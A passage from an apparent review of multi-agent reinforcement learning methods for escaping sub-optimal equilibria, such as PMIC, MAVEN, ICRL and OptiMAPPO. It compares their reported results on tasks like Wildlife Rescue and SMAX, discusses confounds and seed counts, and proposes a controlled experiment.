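| Superior and inferior buffers | Six particle tasks, including Wildlife Rescue (Li and colleagues) | MADDPG, SIC, VM3-AC, MASAC | 10 | PMIC highest on all six | Double Q-learning held back MASAC and VM3-AC on Wildlife Rescue |
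| Superior buffer only | Wildlife Rescue (Hao and colleagues) | MADDPG, DDPG | 5 | IGASIL caught the tiger, its rivals the cat | The methods differ in more than the buffer |
| Entropy bonus | Game with two reward hills (Wei and colleagues) | MADDPG | 50 | MASQL reached the better hill in 72% of runs, MADDPG in none | MASQL also searches over joint actions |
| Team-level diversity | Ten-step matrix game (Mahajan and colleagues) | QMIX | 20 | Median return of 13 against 10 | MAVEN's agents share a signal during play |
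| Agent-level diversity | StarCraft corridor map (Li and Zhu) | QMIX, MAPPO, MAVEN, EOI, PMIC | 5 | TEE 0.90, next best 0.62 | All methods had the same settings |
| Optimistic learning | Target area with a penalty for entering alone (Zhu and colleagues) | Hysteretic and independent learners | 8 | MMQ −18.0, hysteretic learners −50.1 | MMQ also learns to predict next states |

Each family of methods does best in the evaluations run by its own developers, as one would expect when they choose the tasks and baselines. The confounds in these comparisons also mostly favour the winning method.

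The climbing game, which has a known sub-optimal equilibrium, gives the most direct comparison between two families of methods, and OptiMAPPO beat MAVEN on it. Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for OptiMAPPO as for MAPPO in every task, so OptiMAPPO's gain over MAPPO comes from the optimistic update. Its gain over MAVEN could also come from the base algorithm, because MAVEN extends QMIX, not MAPPO.

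### Can extra noise find a first success?

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that is unusually hard for random exploration. Teams play in SMAX, a fast reimplementation of SMAC that doesn't use the StarCraft engine. They receive 1 for winning a battle and 0 otherwise, without the usual rewards for damaging enemies.

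On 2s3z, where each side has two ranged and three close-combat units, MAPPO never won a battle. Nimonkar and colleagues then tried adding noise to its actions, an entropy term to its objective, or noise to its network parameters, but it still never won across a range of settings with five seeds.

An entropy term could hardly have helped here. Until the first win, every battle returns 0, so the returns don't favor any action. The only consistent influence on the agents is then the entropy term, which moves each of them towards uniformly random play, and random play almost never wins a battle.

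Their own method, Independent Contrastive Reinforcement Learning (ICRL), learns from defeats as well:

1. The researchers name a goal, such as a total enemy health of zero.
2. After each episode, each agent takes the situations that the team actually reached and treats them as goals it could have been aiming for.
3. Two networks learn to place an agent's current observation and action close to the goals that tend to follow them.
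4. Each agent picks actions that its networks place close to the named goal.

When a team halves the enemy's health but loses the battle, the agents still learn how to halve it. ICRL reached a peak win rate of 95% on 2s3z, compared with 1% for MASER and 0% for LAGMA, two methods designed for rare rewards.

Standard methods were more competitive in SMACv2's randomised battles. With five agents a side, MAPPO learned a better final policy than ICRL on average, but with ten agents a side ICRL did better. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that random starts make agents explore more widely without added noise.

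This is strong evidence that simple noise can't replace directed exploration when the reward is very rare, but it comes from one map and one base algorithm. It also tests whether a team can find a reward more than whether it can leave a sub-optimal equilibrium. A team that has never won is like the pair in Wildlife Rescue that catches nothing, whereas a team at (B,B) already earns 7 and could lose reward by trying other actions.

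Naming a goal would not solve Wildlife Rescue either, because researchers who name "both agents hold the tiger" as the goal have already found the answer. In a battle, by contrast, the best outcome is known and the difficulty is reaching it.

Agents can complete a task during training without learning to repeat it reliably. In *Loss of Plasticity*, Zang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave two agents a heavy box that they could move only by pushing together, with no reward until the box reached its destination. Over 60,000 training steps, CDS, the diversity method, completed the task 12 times but had a final win rate of 0%. ICES completed it 233 times and finished at 3.2%. QMIX and COIN never completed it.

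Zang and colleagues attribute this partly to networks losing the ability to learn as training goes on. When they trained a fresh network and a heavily used one on the same stored successes, the fresh network soon solved the task reliably, while the used one's win rate stayed close to 0%. Replaying a rare success from a superior buffer may therefore not help a team that has spent millions of steps at (B,B), unless its networks can still learn.

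### Why scores from different papers don't compare

Two studies of the same methods on the same StarCraft maps got very different numbers:

| Map and method | Li and Zhu | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, QMIX | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Corridor, MAPPO | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Corridor, PMIC | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 6h_vs_8z, QMIX | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 6h_vs_8z, MAPPO | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 6h_vs_8z, PMIC | 0.51 | 0.66 |

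On corridor, PMIC is the worst of the three in one study and the best in the other. Football results also differ between studies. Liu and colleagues saw MAPPO and HAPPO stall at a win rate of about 80%. In Song and colleagues' benchmark, the two methods won 66% and 70% of run, pass and shoot attacks, but only about half of corners. Song and colleagues attribute such differences to papers using different scenarios, configurations and metrics. They propose fixed rules, such as ending an attack when the other side wins the ball.

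Son and colleagues tried eight diversity targets for DiCo and kept the best for each task. For HASAC, they used a smaller replay buffer than the original code does, to make updates less variable. Such choices can improve or worsen a baseline's results, especially for a method as sensitive to its weights as PMIC.

Reporting results across settings is fairer than reporting only the best setting. On two tasks, Son and colleagues averaged each method over five settings, with five seeds per setting. A plain weighted novelty bonus scored 0.99 and 1.00, while EFXPLORER scored 1.00 on both. EFXPLORER's remaining advantages were somewhat faster learning and less variation.

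Li and colleagues built PMIC on MADDPG, MASAC, QMIX and RODE, and Yu and colleagues built it on MAPPO, so a weak result may come from the base algorithm or from a poor match between it and PMIC. Base algorithms also tend to include an entropy bonus already. Wu and colleagues write MAPPO's standard objective with an entropy term, and Son and colleagues used entropy weights of 0.015 and 0.01. Comparing MAPPO with an "entropy method" therefore often means comparing a weak entropy bonus with a stronger one.

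Results can depend on training length. In Ye and colleagues' StarCraft experiment, the agents escaped a sub-optimal equilibrium only after about 4 million steps, so a run stopped at 2 million would have counted as a failure. Li and Zhu trained for 5 million steps, and Son and colleagues trained for 30 million on SMAX.

Song and colleagues report each method's highest average win rate during training, which overstates the performance of a team that finds a good convention and then loses it. To measure this effect, Nimonkar and colleagues estimated the probability that ICRL beats MAPPO on a randomly chosen map, which was 94% using peak win rates and 86% using final ones.

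These comparisons use too few seeds. On the 3m map, MAPPO's average win rate in Nimonkar and colleagues' test was 36%, with a standard deviation of 49 points. Two runs at 90% and three at zero would give this result. Escape from a sub-optimal equilibrium also tends to be all or nothing, with each run of Wildlife Rescue ending near 7 or near 11.

If one method escapes the sub-optimal equilibrium in 60% of runs and another in 20%, a standard test (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level) would detect the difference in only about one study out of seven with five runs per method. With about 30 runs per method, it would detect the difference in about four out of five.

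Schäfer and colleagues report their results more carefully than most. They give the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, with 95% confidence intervals, and they plot performance profiles, which show what share of results exceeds each possible score.

The interquartile mean is robust to lucky runs, but it can hide runs that escape a sub-optimal equilibrium. If 4 out of 20 runs in Wildlife Rescue reach 11 and the others stay at 7, the interquartile mean is 7, the same as for a method that never escapes. A performance profile would show the four successes. The share of runs that end at the best equilibrium is the most useful number for this question.

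### An experiment that would settle the comparison

A fair test needs tasks with a known sub-optimal equilibrium, the same base learner for every method, and teams that are already stuck in that equilibrium. Wildlife Rescue, predator–prey with penalties of 0, 2 and 5, and a StarCraft map like the one Ye and colleagues used would cover a range of task sizes.

Researchers would compare six versions of the learner: one with no addition and five that each add a single method (PMIC's buffers, an entropy bonus, a team-level diversity bonus with a shared signal, an agent-level diversity bonus, or optimistic updates). They would repeat the comparison with QMIX and MAPPO as the base, because some additions suit one better than the other.

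Each version would start from three points:

- **Random policies** show whether the method avoids the trap.
- **A saved team at the worse equilibrium** shows whether the method can escape. Every method should receive the same policies and the same stored experience, since even one tiger episode in the buffer would help PMIC.
- **A saved team at the best equilibrium** shows whether the method disrupts good cooperation.

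Every method would get the same number of tuning trials, on games with different payoffs from the test games. The researchers would then fix the settings and run 30 new seeds. They would switch off all bonuses before testing. They would then count the runs that end at the best joint behaviour and apply the one-agent-at-a-time check to the rest.

The StarCraft part would take 1,080 runs (six versions × two bases × three starting points × 30 seeds). Son and colleagues report about an hour of training per run for EFXPLORER on SMAX. At that speed, running eight at a time would take less than six days in total, not counting tuning.

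Testing PMIC with only the superior buffer and with only the inferior buffer would show which one helps a team escape a sub-optimal equilibrium.
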